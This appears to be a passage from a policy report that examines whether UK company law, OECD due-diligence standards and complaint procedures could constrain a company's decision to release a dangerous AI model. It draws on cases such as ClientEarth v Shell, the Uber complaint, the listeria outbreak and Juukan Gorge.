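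Under section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006*, a director must do what he believes in good faith will best promote the company's success, for the benefit of all its members (the shareholders). In doing so he must have regard, among other matters, to:

- the likely long-term consequences of any decision;
- the interests of the company's employees;
- the need to foster business relationships with suppliers, customers and others;
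- the impact of the company's operations on the community and the environment;
- the desirability of a reputation for high standards of business conduct;
- the need to act fairly between members.

The *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* confirm that the list is not exhaustive. A director could therefore consider people abroad, or future generations, even if "the community" does not cover them.

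The section gives directors one objective, the company's success for its members, and lists six matters they must consider in pursuing it. Parliament did not weight or rank these matters, or make any of them a minimum standard. A board would breach the duty if it never considered the community, but would comply if it did so and then decided that the members' interests favoured a different choice. English judges have refused to redo this weighing. In *Iesini v Westrip Holdings* (2009), the judge called it "essentially a commercial decision, which the court is ill-equipped to take".

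In the release example, the section leads directors to the first column of the calculation. They must have regard to the $20 billion of expected harm to others, but the test of their decision is whether they honestly believed it would promote the company's success, and the release is worth $9 billion to the company. Their discretion also protects a decision to hold the model back. If they honestly thought that a company with a reputation for recklessness would not last, a shareholder who wanted the $9 billion would find it just as hard to sue them.

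### ClientEarth's claim

Shell's directors had adopted a strategy in 2021 to make the company net zero by 2050. ClientEarth did not object to the goal but argued that the directors had no credible way of reaching it, and were therefore mismanaging a serious financial risk to Shell. The company had no interim target for cutting the total emissions from customers' use of its products, which make up the vast majority of an oil company's emissions, and it had 27 significant oil and gas projects under construction.

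The charity alleged breaches of section 172 and of section 174, which requires reasonable care, skill and diligence. It argued that, for a company like Shell, these duties implied six more specific ones, such as giving climate risk "appropriate weight" and adopting strategies reasonably likely to meet the company's own targets. Another complaint concerned a Dutch court's order that Shell cut its emissions by 45% by 2030, which an appeal court overturned in 2024. ClientEarth wanted a declaration that the directors had broken their duties and an injunction requiring them to adopt a lawful climate strategy.

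#### The test for permission

Directors owe their duties to the company, so normally only the company can sue them for a breach. As an exception, a shareholder can bring a derivative claim on the company's behalf, but this needs the court's permission. At the first stage, the judge must dismiss the claim unless the shareholder's evidence shows a prima facie case, meaning that the shareholder would get permission if the company gave no answer. This is a higher bar than a seriously arguable case.

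If the claim survives, a full permission hearing follows. The judge must refuse permission if a director complying with section 172 would not pursue the claim. Otherwise the judge weighs factors including whether the shareholder is acting in good faith and the views of other shareholders who have no personal interest in the matter.

ClientEarth's claim failed at the first stage. In *ClientEarth v Shell Plc*, Trower (2023) refused permission on 12 May based on the written papers, and confirmed the refusal on 24 July after a hearing that the charity had requested.

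#### Why the judge refused

Trower accepted that ClientEarth had shown a prima facie case that climate change posed material and foreseeable risks to Shell. The claim failed over the directors' response to those risks.

Trower held that the test under section 172 is the director's own state of mind. A director who has an "honest but unreasonable and mistaken belief" that a decision serves the company does not breach the duty. An irrational decision may be evidence that the directors did not honestly believe in it, but irrationality alone is not enough. Section 174 has a more objective standard, under which ClientEarth had to show that the decision fell outside the range reasonably open to the directors. ClientEarth's main evidence was a long statement by one of its own lawyers, who disclaimed expertise in climate science, economics and oil prices. Trower gave the lawyer's opinions very little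 weight and found that there was no universally accepted method by which Shell could reach its targets.

He thought the more fundamental defect was that ClientEarth had considered only climate risk. Shell's directors had to balance many competing considerations, and the charity had not explained how they had gone so wrong that no reasonable director could have agreed with them. Similarly, he rejected the six specific duties because they would have given one risk a fixed priority that Parliament had not.

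Trower also rejected the remedies ClientEarth sought. He considered an injunction to adopt a lawful strategy too vague to enforce, and thought it might require the court to keep supervising Shell's business. He saw no legitimate purpose in a declaration, because shareholders who disapprove of their directors can say so by voting. Shell's shareholders had backed the strategy with 88.4% of the vote in 2021 and a progress report with 80% in 2022. Investors who supported ClientEarth's claim held about 0.17% of the shares.

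#### Motive and costs

Trower did not doubt that ClientEarth sincerely believed its claim would benefit Shell, but he asked whether it would have sued without its wish to advance its own policy agenda. He inferred from its 27 shares and the size of the case that its real interest was something other than benefiting Shell, and he found too little evidence to rebut that inference. Erskine Chambers' *ClientEarth v Shell plc & Ors* (2023), a summary by the chambers of two of Shell's barristers, calls this approach "an obvious impediment" to derivative claims by activist shareholders.

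The costs ruling adds another obstacle. A company that takes part in the first stage without being invited normally pays its own costs, and Shell had sent three senior barristers and a junior. Trower (2023), in *ClientEarth v Shell Plc & Ors*, nevertheless ordered the charity to pay. He cited the publicity, the challenge to the whole board's future strategy, the charity's tiny shareholding and the expense of a full permission hearing. He also wrote that he might have found such a hearing necessary without Shell's submissions, which is odd because the first stage is meant to show how a claim looks before the company has answered it.

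The Court of Appeal refused to hear the case in November 2023. In ClientEarth's press release *Court fails to engage with key climate risk arguments* (2023), the group's lawyer predicted that courts would inevitably hold directors liable for mismanaging climate risk.

#### A former judge's objections

Robert Carnwath, a former Supreme Court judge, found almost all of this unpersuasive in *ClientEarth v Shell* (Carnwath, 2024). He argues that the directors had already balanced the competing considerations when they chose the 2050 goal, so the only question left was whether they had any credible means of reaching it. In his view, a lawyer's statement could show what they had decided, as it routinely does in cases against public authorities. He agrees that the injunction was unsuitable but thinks a declaration would have had a powerful effect, because the board would have felt bound to put things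 right. On motive, he argues that every shareholder who sues has some purpose of their own, and that ClientEarth was asking Shell to carry out Shell's own strategy.

His points about evidence and the declaration are strong. He is less convincing on balancing, because a board that sets a goal for 2050 still has to weigh that goal against the company's other needs each year. Even if ClientEarth had won on all these points, it would only have reached the full permission hearing.

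### A shareholder's claim over the release

Suppose the developer in the release example were an English company, and a shareholder learned of the weapons tests before the launch. The Act covers proposed decisions as well as past ones, so she would not have to wait for harm to occur before bringing a claim.

On the example's numbers, the shareholder would lose, because she would be suing on behalf of a company that stood to gain $9 billion. If the added chance of catastrophe is between 1 in 2,100 and 1 in 100, a derivative claim has little basis, because the loss that makes the release wrong falls on people outside the company. She could argue that no sensible board risks the company's existence for $10 billion, but how much risk a company should take is the kind of judgement that Trower left to directors.

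Suppose the true chance were 1 in 50 and the company's expected loss were $20 billion. She would still have to show that no reasonable board could have put the chance below the company's break-even point of 1 in 100. If competent people's estimates ranged from 1 in 20 to 1 in 5,000, the directors could choose one that favoured release. No universally accepted method exists for turning a test result into the probability of an epidemic, and she would need an expert from the start. Her best evidence would be a report to the board from the company's own testers putting the chance at 1 in 50, with no evidence to the contrary.

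To prove bad faith, a shareholder would need evidence of what the directors believed. Messages showing that they expected the launch to damage the company, but approved it to please a founder or protect a bonus, would be enough. Proof that they had deliberately avoided seeing the test results might also be enough. Staff concerns raised under Provision 6 and minutes kept under Provision 8 could contain such evidence, but she would have no right to see them at this stage. ClientEarth built its case largely from published documents, whereas a shareholder worried about an unreleased model would probably depend on a leak.

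The company might also have promised not to release a model that gave real help with biological weapons. AI developers publish commitments of this kind, and breaking one seems a clearer case of the mismatch between goals and means that ClientEarth complained about. On Carnwath's reasoning, the promise would show that the board had already weighed the competing considerations, but on Trower's, the directors must keep an open mind and could reconsider the promise when a rival got ahead.

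#### Whether a sharper risk would help

The danger from one model is more sudden and more specific than climate change, which would make it easier for the shareholder to get a remedy. An order not to release a named model until further tests are complete is precise, and a court could immediately tell whether the company had obeyed it, so Trower's objection to supervising a whole business strategy would mostly not apply. The shareholder could also apply for an urgent temporary injunction before the court decided whether to give her permission to continue the claim.

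The court might also rule too late. In the Shell case, eight weeks passed between the company's written submissions and the first refusal, and the developer's rival is only weeks ahead. A claimant could seek a temporary injunction, but would usually have to promise to compensate the other side if it later proved unjustified. Here the compensation could run to billions of dollars, so few charities or individual shareholders could credibly make that promise.

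A pension fund might have the money to sue, but its motive could count against it. If it sued to protect its other investments, or its members' lives, it would have a purpose beyond the company's success. Under Trower's test, the judge would ask whether the fund would have sued without that purpose. Carnwath's more generous view depends on the claimant's interests coinciding with the company's, and in the release example they conflict.

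### How creditors gained some protection

English law does make directors seriously consider one group besides shareholders, the company's creditors. Section 172 is subject to any rule that requires directors to consider creditors' interests, and the Supreme Court examined that rule in *BTI v Sequana* (2022). In 2009 the directors of AWA, a paper company, paid a €135 million dividend to its parent, Sequana. AWA was solvent at the time but faced an uncertain bill for cleaning up a polluted American river, and it became insolvent almost ten years later.

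The court held that directors must consider creditors' interests when the company is insolvent or on the verge of it, or when insolvent liquidation or administration is probable. The worse the company's position, the more weight those interests carry, and they take priority over shareholders' interests once insolvent liquidation is inevitable. A real risk of insolvency at some later date is not enough. AWA's directors won on this point because insolvency was neither imminent nor probable when they paid the dividend.

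The reasoning behind the rule fits the release example. Shareholders in a nearly insolvent company have little left to lose, so they benefit from gambles whose losses would fall on creditors. The AI developer's shareholders are in a similar position for any harm beyond the company's $1 trillion value. But a 1-in-1,000 chance of ruin is far below probable insolvency, and the people an epidemic would kill are not creditors beforehand. Survivors and bereaved families might become creditors after the catastrophe, when the company had almost nothing left to pay them. Even then, the directors would owe the duty to the company, and a liquidator would normally be the one to enforce it.

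### Proposals to rewrite the duty

The Better Business Act is a proposed amendment to section 172 that a coalition of British companies has promoted since 2021. Under the draft, a company's purpose would be to benefit its members while also benefiting society and the environment and reducing the harm it does to both, with the aim of eliminating that harm. Companies can already write a wider purpose into their articles, and British companies with B Corp certification do so. The amendment would make a wider purpose the default for all companies.

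Supporters argue that a voluntary system leaves responsible companies to compete with others that push costs onto the public. They also think many directors read section 172 as an instruction to put shareholders first, despite the other factors it lists, and that a clearer duty would give directors confidence to refuse a harmful but profitable course. In the release example, a director who objected to the launch could then say that reducing the $20 billion of expected harm was part of the company's purpose, and her colleagues would need a reason beyond the $9 billion to go ahead.

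The main argument against the amendment is that a duty to several groups at once would be hard to enforce. The government's Company Law Review considered and rejected such a duty before the 2006 Act. If judges enforced it, they would be making business decisions, and if they did not, directors would have wide, unchecked discretion. *ClientEarth v Shell* makes the second outcome more likely, because Trower deferred to the directors on the grounds that they had many considerations to balance, and the amendment would add more. The amendment would also leave enforcement to shareholders. Changing a decision to launch a model would probably require a firmer rule, such as a ban on releasing models above a stated level of danger, and a public body that could enforce it in court.

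### The UK rules on the four tests

**Reach** is poor, since no frontier developer has to report against the Code. Section 172 does bind the directors of Google DeepMind's UK company. The company publishes a yearly section 172(1) statement on how they met the duty, but the government proposed in 2026 to abolish such statements.

The UK Code covers less than King V. It has no provision on AI, and its account of principal risks centres on threats to the company. Section 172, which is law, unlike either code, requires directors to consider the community but allows them to decide against its interests.

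Only the company and, with a judge's permission, its shareholders can sue directors under section 172. Employees can raise concerns under the Code but cannot sue, and the people a released model might harm have no role at all.

A company that departs from the Code only has to explain why to its shareholders, and Rio Tinto was reporting on its compliance with the Code when it destroyed ancient Aboriginal rock shelters in 2020. Shareholders do have one strong power, their vote. Under Provision 18 every director should stand for re-election each year, and company law lets a simple majority remove a director sooner. If 20% or more vote against the board's recommendation on any resolution, the company should consult shareholders and report back within six months. Investors could use these votes to stop a dangerous release without proving anything in court, but in the release example they would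 be voting against a $9 billion gain for their own company.

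## The OECD standards and the complaint against Uber

ClientEarth had to own shares in Shell before it could sue the directors, and its wider motives then counted against it. A complaint under the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises requires neither shares nor a judge's permission. In the release example, a charity, a trade union or a worried resident of another continent could bring one against the developer. The Guidelines have a complaint procedure, unlike the G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance, which people often confuse with them, partly because the OECD revised both in 2023.

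### Principles for governments, Guidelines for companies

The G20/OECD Principles advise governments on company law and listing rules. They are not binding, although the World Bank has used them to assess countries' governance rules. Their final chapter, on sustainability and resilience, recommends that national rules take account of stakeholders' rights and interests, encourage companies to cooperate with stakeholders, and let employees report illegal or unethical conduct to the board or the authorities. It also recommends that stakeholders be able to obtain redress where the law already protects them.

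The Principles recommend that directors have a duty to act in the best interest of the company and its shareholders while taking stakeholders' interests into account. This duty is close to the one in section 172, and a board that applied it to the release example could reach the same decision to release. The provision on redress adds little because it depends on what national law already protects.

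The OECD Guidelines address companies directly. Governments first adopted them in 1976, and their 11 chapters cover subjects such as human rights, the environment, disclosure and technology. They recommend due diligence, the process by which a company finds, prevents and accounts for the harm it might do. They also recommend that the company consult the people it could affect before it makes major decisions.

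The Guidelines define risk as the likelihood of harm to people, the environment and society, whereas King V's practice on stakeholders covers risks to the organisation. Under the Guidelines, the risk the company should manage in the release example is the $20 billion of expected harm to others, and its own expected loss of $1 billion is a separate business matter.

### The guidance on AI

The OECD (2026) applied this approach to AI in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which its committees approved in January 2026. The guidance covers suppliers of money, data and computing power, companies that build and deploy AI systems, and companies that use them. Frontier developers belong mainly to the second group. The guidance has six steps, which a company should repeat as its systems change.

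| Step | What the company should do | In the release example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Policies and management | Set thresholds for the severity and likelihood of harm, and give the board responsibility | A limit on the added chance of mass death, set before the test results arrive |
| 2. Identify and assess | Examine intended uses and foreseeable misuse | The weapons tests and the 1-in-1,000 estimate |
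| 3. Cease, prevent and mitigate | Add safeguards, restrict access, release in stages or suspend the system | Better filters, access for vetted customers only, or no release |
| 4. Track | Check whether the measures work | How many dangerous requests still get through |
| 5. Communicate | Publish the significant risks, how the company ranked them and what it did | The test results, without details that would help an attacker |
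| 6. Remedy | Restore the people harmed, as far as possible | Compensation from a company that has lost its entire value |

The practical examples under these steps cover more than a model's release. A company that doubts it can train a safe model at the planned scale could train a smaller one first. It should also consider theft of a model and misuse inside the company before deployment. King V covers development and use, but only in general terms.

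The guidance says little about catastrophic risk. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks come first in its list of high-risk uses, so it clearly covers the danger in the release example. But the words "catastrophic" and "loss of control" never appear, and "systemic risk" appears only in a table row that cites the EU's AI Act. The OECD explains that it took a "risk-agnostic" approach so that the text would not become outdated. That is reasonable for guidance that covers banks and hospitals as well as AI laboratories, but it gives frontier developers no standard for how much catastrophic risk is too much.

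#### Ranking the risks

A company that cannot deal with every risk at once should start with the most significant, judged by severity and likelihood. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches, and whether anyone can put it right. A deadly epidemic would score as high as possible on all three.

Suppose the same model also has a one-in-two chance of leaking personal data, which would cost each of a million users $100. The expected harm is $50 million. The epidemic is 500 times less likely, but its expected harm of $20 billion is 400 times greater, so a company that multiplied severity by likelihood would deal with the epidemic first.

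The guidance does not require this calculation. When one risk is unlikely but very severe and another is likely but milder, the company should show that it is monitoring both and can respond to whichever it "considers most significant at that time". A developer could therefore put the data leak first if it could defend its reasoning. The ranking sets only the order of work, not how far to reduce the danger before launch. The OECD describes due diligence as a standard of improvement rather than perfection.

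#### Causing, contributing and being linked

How a company should respond to a harm depends on its part in it. A company that causes harm should stop and provide a remedy. A company that contributes to harm done by someone else should end its contribution, help to remedy the damage and use its influence over the other party. Contributing includes making it easier for the other party to cause the harm, if the company's part is substantial. If the harm is only linked to the company's products through a business relationship, the company should use its influence but need not provide a remedy itself.

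In the release example, whoever made the weapon would cause the epidemic. Whether the developer contributed is harder to say. In one example from the guidance, a firm sells software for monitoring workers to a company with a record of illegal union-busting. The seller contributes to the abuse because the intended use was likely to do harm, the product lacked safeguards, and the customer's record was a warning. When a university obtains the same software for research and then secretly monitors its own staff, the seller does not contribute, because neither the stated use nor the customer gave cause for concern.

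The developer would compare itself to the seller in the university case, since it sells a general-purpose model to customers who mostly want help with their work. A complainant would reply that the developer had found both the danger and the gaps in the safeguards in its own tests, and that companies should consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The complainant has the better argument, because the university's seller had no such warning. But neither example settles whether the developer is merely linked to the harm, which would give it a much weaker responsibility.

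#### Suspension, control points and investors

The sentence most useful to someone trying to stop a launch covers harm that is severe and already happening, or significant and imminent. In those cases, it is "important to cease development and deployment" until the company can manage the risk. The developer would say that an epidemic with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening is not imminent. A complainant could reply that the risk begins on launch day, but "imminent" does not normally describe something that will probably never happen.

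A box on suspending AI systems sets strict conditions for putting a model back into use once it has proved capable of harm. The company should test the model extensively, ideally with outsiders involved, and may have to retire it. This would help most if dangerous requests started getting through after launch, but it would not affect copies of a model whose weights the company had already published.

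The same box mentions coordinating with industry or government. Coordination could ease the pressure from the rival, because neither company would lose its place if both delayed. However, competition authorities are suspicious when rivals agree to hold back products. The OECD advises companies to consult those authorities and notes that credible joint initiatives do not usually break competition law, but its guidance does not give companies immunity.

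Another box covers "control points", which are companies that are especially useful to check because they deal with many others. One possible example it gives is developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. A bank or hospital could check the developer's due diligence instead of examining every product built on its model. But customers have little influence over a launch if they cannot leave the developer, and a separate box on ending business relationships acknowledges that they may find it difficult or impossible to leave the few companies that develop such models.

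Investors have more options under the guidance, which suggests that they question companies, file shareholder resolutions, vote against directors and, as a last resort, sell their holdings. Its evidence that this works is modest. An investor coalition approached 44 technology companies that had no public AI principles, and the OECD reports that the effort helped push 14 companies to announce some. Publishing principles costs a company almost nothing, whereas the board in the release example would have to give up $9 billion.

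#### What campaigners wanted

OECD Watch, a network of civil-society groups that monitors the Guidelines, called the final text of the guidance disappointing. It wanted worked examples of AI's harms to human rights, workers, competition and the environment, and an explicit warning about repressive governments that use AI. It also wanted the OECD to say plainly that other AI standards and laws are weak on consultation and remedies. OECD Watch still considers the guidance useful because it applies all six steps to AI and emphasises consulting the people affected.

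The criticism is fair, but more examples would not fix the main weakness for catastrophic risk, which is that the board could still be free to decide how much of each harm to accept. OECD Watch says the OECD plans to publish online models for applying the guidance to particular risks, and one on biological weapons could at least suggest a threshold for acceptable risk.

### How the Uber complaint went

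Each of the 52 governments that adhere to the Guidelines must have a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the Guidelines and hears complaints. The Dutch office has four independent members who handle complaints, and officials from four ministries advise them, according to OECD Watch's *NCP The Netherlands*. If a company refuses mediation, the members normally examine the complaint anyway.

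On 6 April 2021 the International Alliance of App-Based Transport Workers (IAATW), a federation of drivers' organisations, complained to this office about Uber. It alleged that Uber had failed to carry out due diligence on drivers' safety, earnings and hours, and on the deactivation of their accounts. The problems it described arose in countries including Costa Rica, India, Nigeria and the United Kingdom.

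A complaint goes through up to five stages. First, contact points in different countries agree on which of them will lead. According to the OECD's record of the Uber case, the Dutch contact point led because a Dutch subsidiary signed the contracts with drivers in several of the countries. The lead contact point then makes an initial assessment of whether the issues deserve further examination, and in 2022 the Dutch members decided that they did.

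In the third stage, the office offers to help the two sides reach an agreement, usually through mediation. According to the OECD, both sides accepted the offer but could not agree on the terms of reference. The federation's president blamed Uber, saying in IAATW's *Landmark Statement by the Dutch Government Recommends Uber Address Issues with Wages* (2025) that the company had not agreed to take part and had instead signed secret contracts with other unions.

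The fourth stage ended on 21 May 2025 with a final statement that found three failures:

- Uber had not done enough due diligence on drivers' earnings, despite a significant risk that they fell short of a living wage.
- Its deactivation practices did not meet the standards for transparency, non-discrimination and complaints, particularly given the risks of algorithmic decisions and allegations of racial bias.
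- It had not engaged in real two-way communication with drivers and their representatives.

The office recommended changes on all three points and planned to check progress a year later, which is the fifth stage.

The finding on deactivation is the most useful one for a complaint about an AI model. Van der Neut (2025), in *Due Diligence and the Solo Self-Employed*, points out that the Dutch office treated decisions made by AI as a matter of international human rights. The office also judged Uber's past conduct by the 2011 edition of the Guidelines, so the Guidelines could apply to an algorithm even before the OECD wrote any AI guidance. But the drivers were identifiable people who could describe what had happened to them, whereas a complaint about a 1-in-1,000 chance of an epidemic would not yet have any such witnesses.

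The office had no power to make Uber pay anyone. In August 2026 the Dutch privacy regulator fined the company €825 million for similar conduct, after it used automated systems to deactivate European drivers without properly informing them (DutchNews.nl's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, 2026). Uber is appealing. It denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber*). The regulator was also slow, since the events dated from 2020 to 2022, but binding law let it impose a fine large enough to affect the company's next decision.

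### What complaints achieved in 2025

Contact points received 120 complaints in 2025, more than twice the previous record, according to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026). Thirteen concerned the information and communication sector, which includes AI companies. None of the cases the annual report describes is about a frontier AI model, but the report does not name the companies involved in most of the 13, so such a complaint may exist.

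The offices closed 56 cases during the year. They had rejected 26 of them and taken the other 30 to a conclusion. They accepted 86% of the closed cases from charities and other non-governmental organisations, 63% of those from trade unions and 39% of those from individuals.

Seven of the 30 concluded cases ended in agreement. In another seven, the contact point found that the company had not observed the Guidelines. Recommendations were more common, appearing in 83% of final statements, but it is less clear whether companies act on them. Contact points reported following up on recommendations in only six cases in 2025. They found that two companies had carried out all of the recommendations and two had carried out none, and they drew no conclusion in the other two cases.

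Concluded cases took an average of 883 days, or about 29 months, compared with the recommended 12 to 14 months. Offices have an average of 1.79 full-time posts, and 15 have less than one. The Dutch office has more staff than most, but the OECD's *Dutch NCP is trusted and effective* (2026) found that heavy caseloads and complex international cases often delayed its work.

### A complaint about the release

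If a charity learned that the developer in the release example was about to launch, it could complain before any harm occurred, because the Guidelines cover potential as well as actual harm. Its complaint might run roughly as follows.

1. The company plans to release a model that gives real help with biological weapons, although its safeguards miss some requests.
2. It has not done adequate due diligence, because it has set no limit on the added chance of mass death and has not consulted anyone who speaks for the people at risk.
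3. By releasing the model, it would contribute to a foreseeable threat to the right to life.
4. The evidence is the company's own safety report, with an independent expert's estimate of the danger.
5. The company should delay the launch, let outsiders test the safeguards, publish its limit and then release the model in stages, starting with vetted customers.

The charity would have to choose an office. The American one is the obvious choice for a developer based in the United States, but it has traditionally declined to rule on whether a company observed the Guidelines. The Dutch office does rule on this, so the charity might prefer it if the developer had a Dutch subsidiary. The two offices would then have to agree on which should lead. In 2025, the home country's office led in two-thirds of cases where both the company's home country and the country where the problem arose adhered to the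 Guidelines.

If the 2025 rates hold, with 86% of such complaints passing the first assessment and 83% of concluded cases producing recommendations, the charity has about a 70% chance of obtaining some. Its chance of a formal finding against the company is about 20%, and an agreement is about as likely. These estimates are rough because they come from a few dozen cases, most about quite different problems. A formal finding would be less likely at an office that avoids making such findings.

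The time a complaint takes is a bigger problem. One filed on the day the company announced its launch would take more than a year on the recommended schedule, 29 months at the average pace and just over four years at the pace of the Uber case. The rival in the example is weeks ahead, and no contact point can order the company to wait while the complaint is pending.

A complaint against Telenor, a Norwegian telecoms company, shows what this means for a decision that a company cannot easily reverse. In July 2021, a research group acting for 474 organisations in Myanmar complained that Telenor had not properly considered the risks of its plan to sell its business there, including the risks to people's personal data. Telenor completed the sale in March 2022. In December 2025, the Norwegian contact point found that Telenor's due diligence had been insufficient and recommended that work continue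 on support for people whose digital records put them at risk.

The charity might do better to complain about the developer's general release policy than about a single launch. The developer could replace several models during a 29-month case, but it would probably still be using some version of the policy at the end, so a recommendation to set a firm limit on risk could influence later launches.

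In the meantime, publicity would be the charity's best means of pressure, but the Dutch office advises both sides not to publicize a complaint because doing so could damage the dialogue. They may still disclose that the complaint exists.

### Pressure from elsewhere

Contact points cannot punish a company, so the effect of a finding depends on who else acts on it. Governments could do so when they decide which companies to support. According to the OECD, 17% of contact points report companies' involvement in complaints to the officials who decide on export credits, trade advocacy and similar support. The Dutch government considers a company's attitude to a complaint when it chooses participants for trade missions. Losing such support might worry a mining company that needs state-backed loans, but it would matter little to an AI developer that can raise tens of billions of dollars from private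 investors.

Public procurement has more potential, since governments buy a lot of AI. A ministry could require its suppliers to follow the guidance, and could write its own risk limit into the contract. But the Guidelines do not oblige it to do either, and a government that depended on a supplier's model might be reluctant to lose access to it.

Courts can also give the Guidelines some legal force. Van der Neut notes that claimants could use a final statement in a civil case to help define a vague legal standard, such as a duty of care. The Dutch order against Shell drew on the Guidelines in this way. It was later overturned, but the appeal court still accepted that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions. A similar argument could be worth trying against an AI developer in the Netherlands, though it would be harder to make in Delaware.

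In 2024, the EU turned much of the OECD's approach into binding law through the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive. In December 2025, lawmakers agreed amendments that narrowed the directive considerably. It now covers non-EU companies only if their turnover in the EU exceeds €1.5 billion, as Alphabet's and Meta's does. Covered companies have until July 2029 to comply. National regulators will be able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover, but the amendments removed an EU-wide right for victims to sue.

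The directive fits the release example badly. It covers a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and parts of its supply and distribution chain, but generally not what customers do with a product. A developer would argue that a terrorist's misuse of its model was outside the directive's scope. A regulator could answer that deciding to release the model was part of the company's own operations, and that the directive protects the right to life. If that argument succeeded, the regulator could order the company to stop, and could take interim measures if severe and irreparable harm was imminent. These powers would give the regulator real leverage, but they depend on an untested reading of a law that does not yet apply.

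OECD Watch's *Annual analysis of community and NGO-led National Contact Point complaints* (2026) concludes that voluntary standards alone do not make companies act responsibly and calls for binding regulation. This conclusion carries some weight because OECD Watch helps people use the complaint procedure and credits it with changing some companies' practices.

### The OECD standards on the four tests

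| Test | G20/OECD Principles | OECD Guidelines and AI guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Governments only | Multinationals operating in or from 52 countries, as a recommendation |
| Content | Directors take account of stakeholders | Harm to outsiders counts for its own sake, but with no limit on acceptable risk |
| Standing | Nobody | Anyone with an interest in the matter |
| Consequence | None for a company | Public findings and recommendations, usually years later |

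The Principles can influence a launch only if a government turns them into law or a listing rule. Even then, the duty they recommend for directors would not clearly change the decision.

The Guidelines cover more frontier developers than King V or the UK Code, including all the American ones, since the United States has adhered to them. China has not, but a Chinese developer that offered its models in France could still face a complaint there. The French contact point examined a complaint against the fashion retailer Shein, which has its headquarters outside the adhering countries, and found that it had not observed several provisions. Shein disputed the findings, and no one could compel it to accept them.

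The Guidelines' rules on standing are far more generous than those of company law. Someone who might die in an epidemic can complain in her own name, without owning a share or showing that the model's release would hurt the company. If the developer ignored her, she could expect a published statement recommending improvements, probably after the developer had replaced the model.

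## Tiger Brands and Rio Tinto: serious harm at companies that followed the codes

The codes have a much longer record in food and mining than in AI. Tiger Brands, South Africa's biggest food producer, was reporting under the King Code when contaminated meat from one of its factories killed more than 200 people in 2017 and 2018. Rio Tinto, an Anglo-Australian mining company, was reporting under the UK Code when it blew up two ancient rock shelters in May 2020. In both cases people outside the boardroom eventually forced a response, but in very different ways and at very different speeds.

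### The listeria outbreak

Listeriosis is an infection people catch from contaminated food, and it is most dangerous to newborn babies, pregnant women and the elderly. *Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in South Africa, 2017–2018*, which describes the investigation's laboratory work, dates the first alert to mid-June 2017 and the peak to mid-November. In mid-February 2018, investigators traced the outbreak to ready-to-eat meat from Enterprise Foods, a Tiger Brands subsidiary, by comparing the bacteria's genomes. The main product was polony, a cheap sausage that people often eat cold.

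The listeriosis outbreak was the largest ever reported. *Detection and Molecular Characterization of Listeria monocytogenes and Listeria spp. Isolates*, a later study of cattle farms, gives 216 deaths and more than 1,060 cases. SAnews' *Health Department welcomes Tiger Brands’ listeriosis class action settlement* (2025) gives the government's figures of 218 deaths and more than 820 people affected. The two case counts nearly agree if the 820 excludes those who died.

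#### What the company had reported

King IV replaced King III during the outbreak, and under both codes boards were supposed to take account of stakeholders. South African law also required Tiger Brands, as a listed company, to have a social and ethics committee. So on paper, Tiger Brands had most of what King V would give an AI developer.

Tiger Brands published its 2017 integrated report, which covered environmental, social and governance matters, after releasing its preliminary results on 27 November. The outbreak had just peaked, and nobody had yet traced it to the company. Directors who knew nothing about the contamination could honestly have told shareholders that they were satisfied with the company's controls.

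No court has heard the evidence, so it is still unclear whether the directors knew anything. If they knew nothing, the committee and the reporting had failed to alert them to the danger. If they had some warning, the reporting failed to pass it on to the public. People who bought polony in December 2017 were equally at risk either way.

#### The recall

The health minister, Aaron Motsoaledi, named the factory in Polokwane as the source on 4 March 2018, and the consumer regulator ordered a recall. Tiger Brands withdrew the products and stopped production at the plants involved. Its chief executive, Lawrence MacDougall, said he knew of no direct link between the products and the deaths. He stayed in the job until 2020, the year the company sold its processed-meat business.

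Almost nine months had passed between the alert and the recall. The investigators considered finding the source in eight months remarkably quick, given the number of cases and their limited staff and money. State scientists and a minister stopped the outbreak. The lasting reform also came from the government, which changed public health law to require doctors to report listeriosis.

#### The class action

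The victims sued under consumer-protection and negligence law, which do not depend on King. On 12 December 2018, a court certified their class action, allowing a few representatives to sue for everyone affected. More than seven years later, Wilson (2026) described the hearing as "already long overdue" in *Ngobeni and Others v National Health Laboratory Service and Others*.

In February 2025, Tiger Brands agreed to make advance payments to claimants with urgent medical needs (Tembo, 2025, *Victims of listeriosis outbreak receive relief for urgent medical needs*). Three months later it offered full compensation for all proven damages, without admitting liability. According to *South Africa's Tiger Brands Offers Settlement to Plaintiffs in Listeriosis Class Action* (Insurance Journal, 2025), the two sides still had to agree on how to assess each person's losses, and the company said it would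 keep the terms private to protect the claimants.

The state laboratories, not Tiger Brands, caused the latest delay. The claimants' lawyers needed the laboratories' records to prove where the outbreak came from and to identify more victims. Tiger Brands supported their application, but the laboratories filed a 44-page affidavit the night before the hearing and sent nobody to explain it. On 17 April 2026, Wilson ordered the laboratories to release the records.

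In a notice to the claimants dated 30 April, the lawyers said that talks were continuing and that they were preparing for trial (The Citizen, *Listeriosis class action settlement in limbo as health bodies ordered to hand over records*). By August the laboratories had handed over the records, but there was still no settlement (Westerdale, 2026, *Listeriosis class action update*).

Wilson also observed that the laboratories' investigation appeared to be the main factual basis for the claim. Although the company had published governance reports every year, the victims had to rely on the state's test results to prove their case. An AI developer's victims would find it harder to prove theirs, because in most countries no public laboratory could trace an epidemic to a particular model's answers.

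### Juukan Gorge

The two rock shelters stood in the Pilbara, an iron-ore region of Western Australia, on the land of the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people. Humans had used the site for about 46,000 years. On 24 May 2020 Rio Tinto destroyed both shelters to expand a mine.

The blast was legal because a state minister had consented to it in 2013 under a 1972 heritage law. The following year, archaeologists Rio had paid to excavate the site recovered about 7,000 objects, including part of a 4,000-year-old belt of plaited human hair. DNA from the hair linked its owners to the people who hold the land today. The excavation showed the site was far more important than anyone had realised in 2013, but the law had no procedure for reopening the consent, and Rio did not reconsider its plan.

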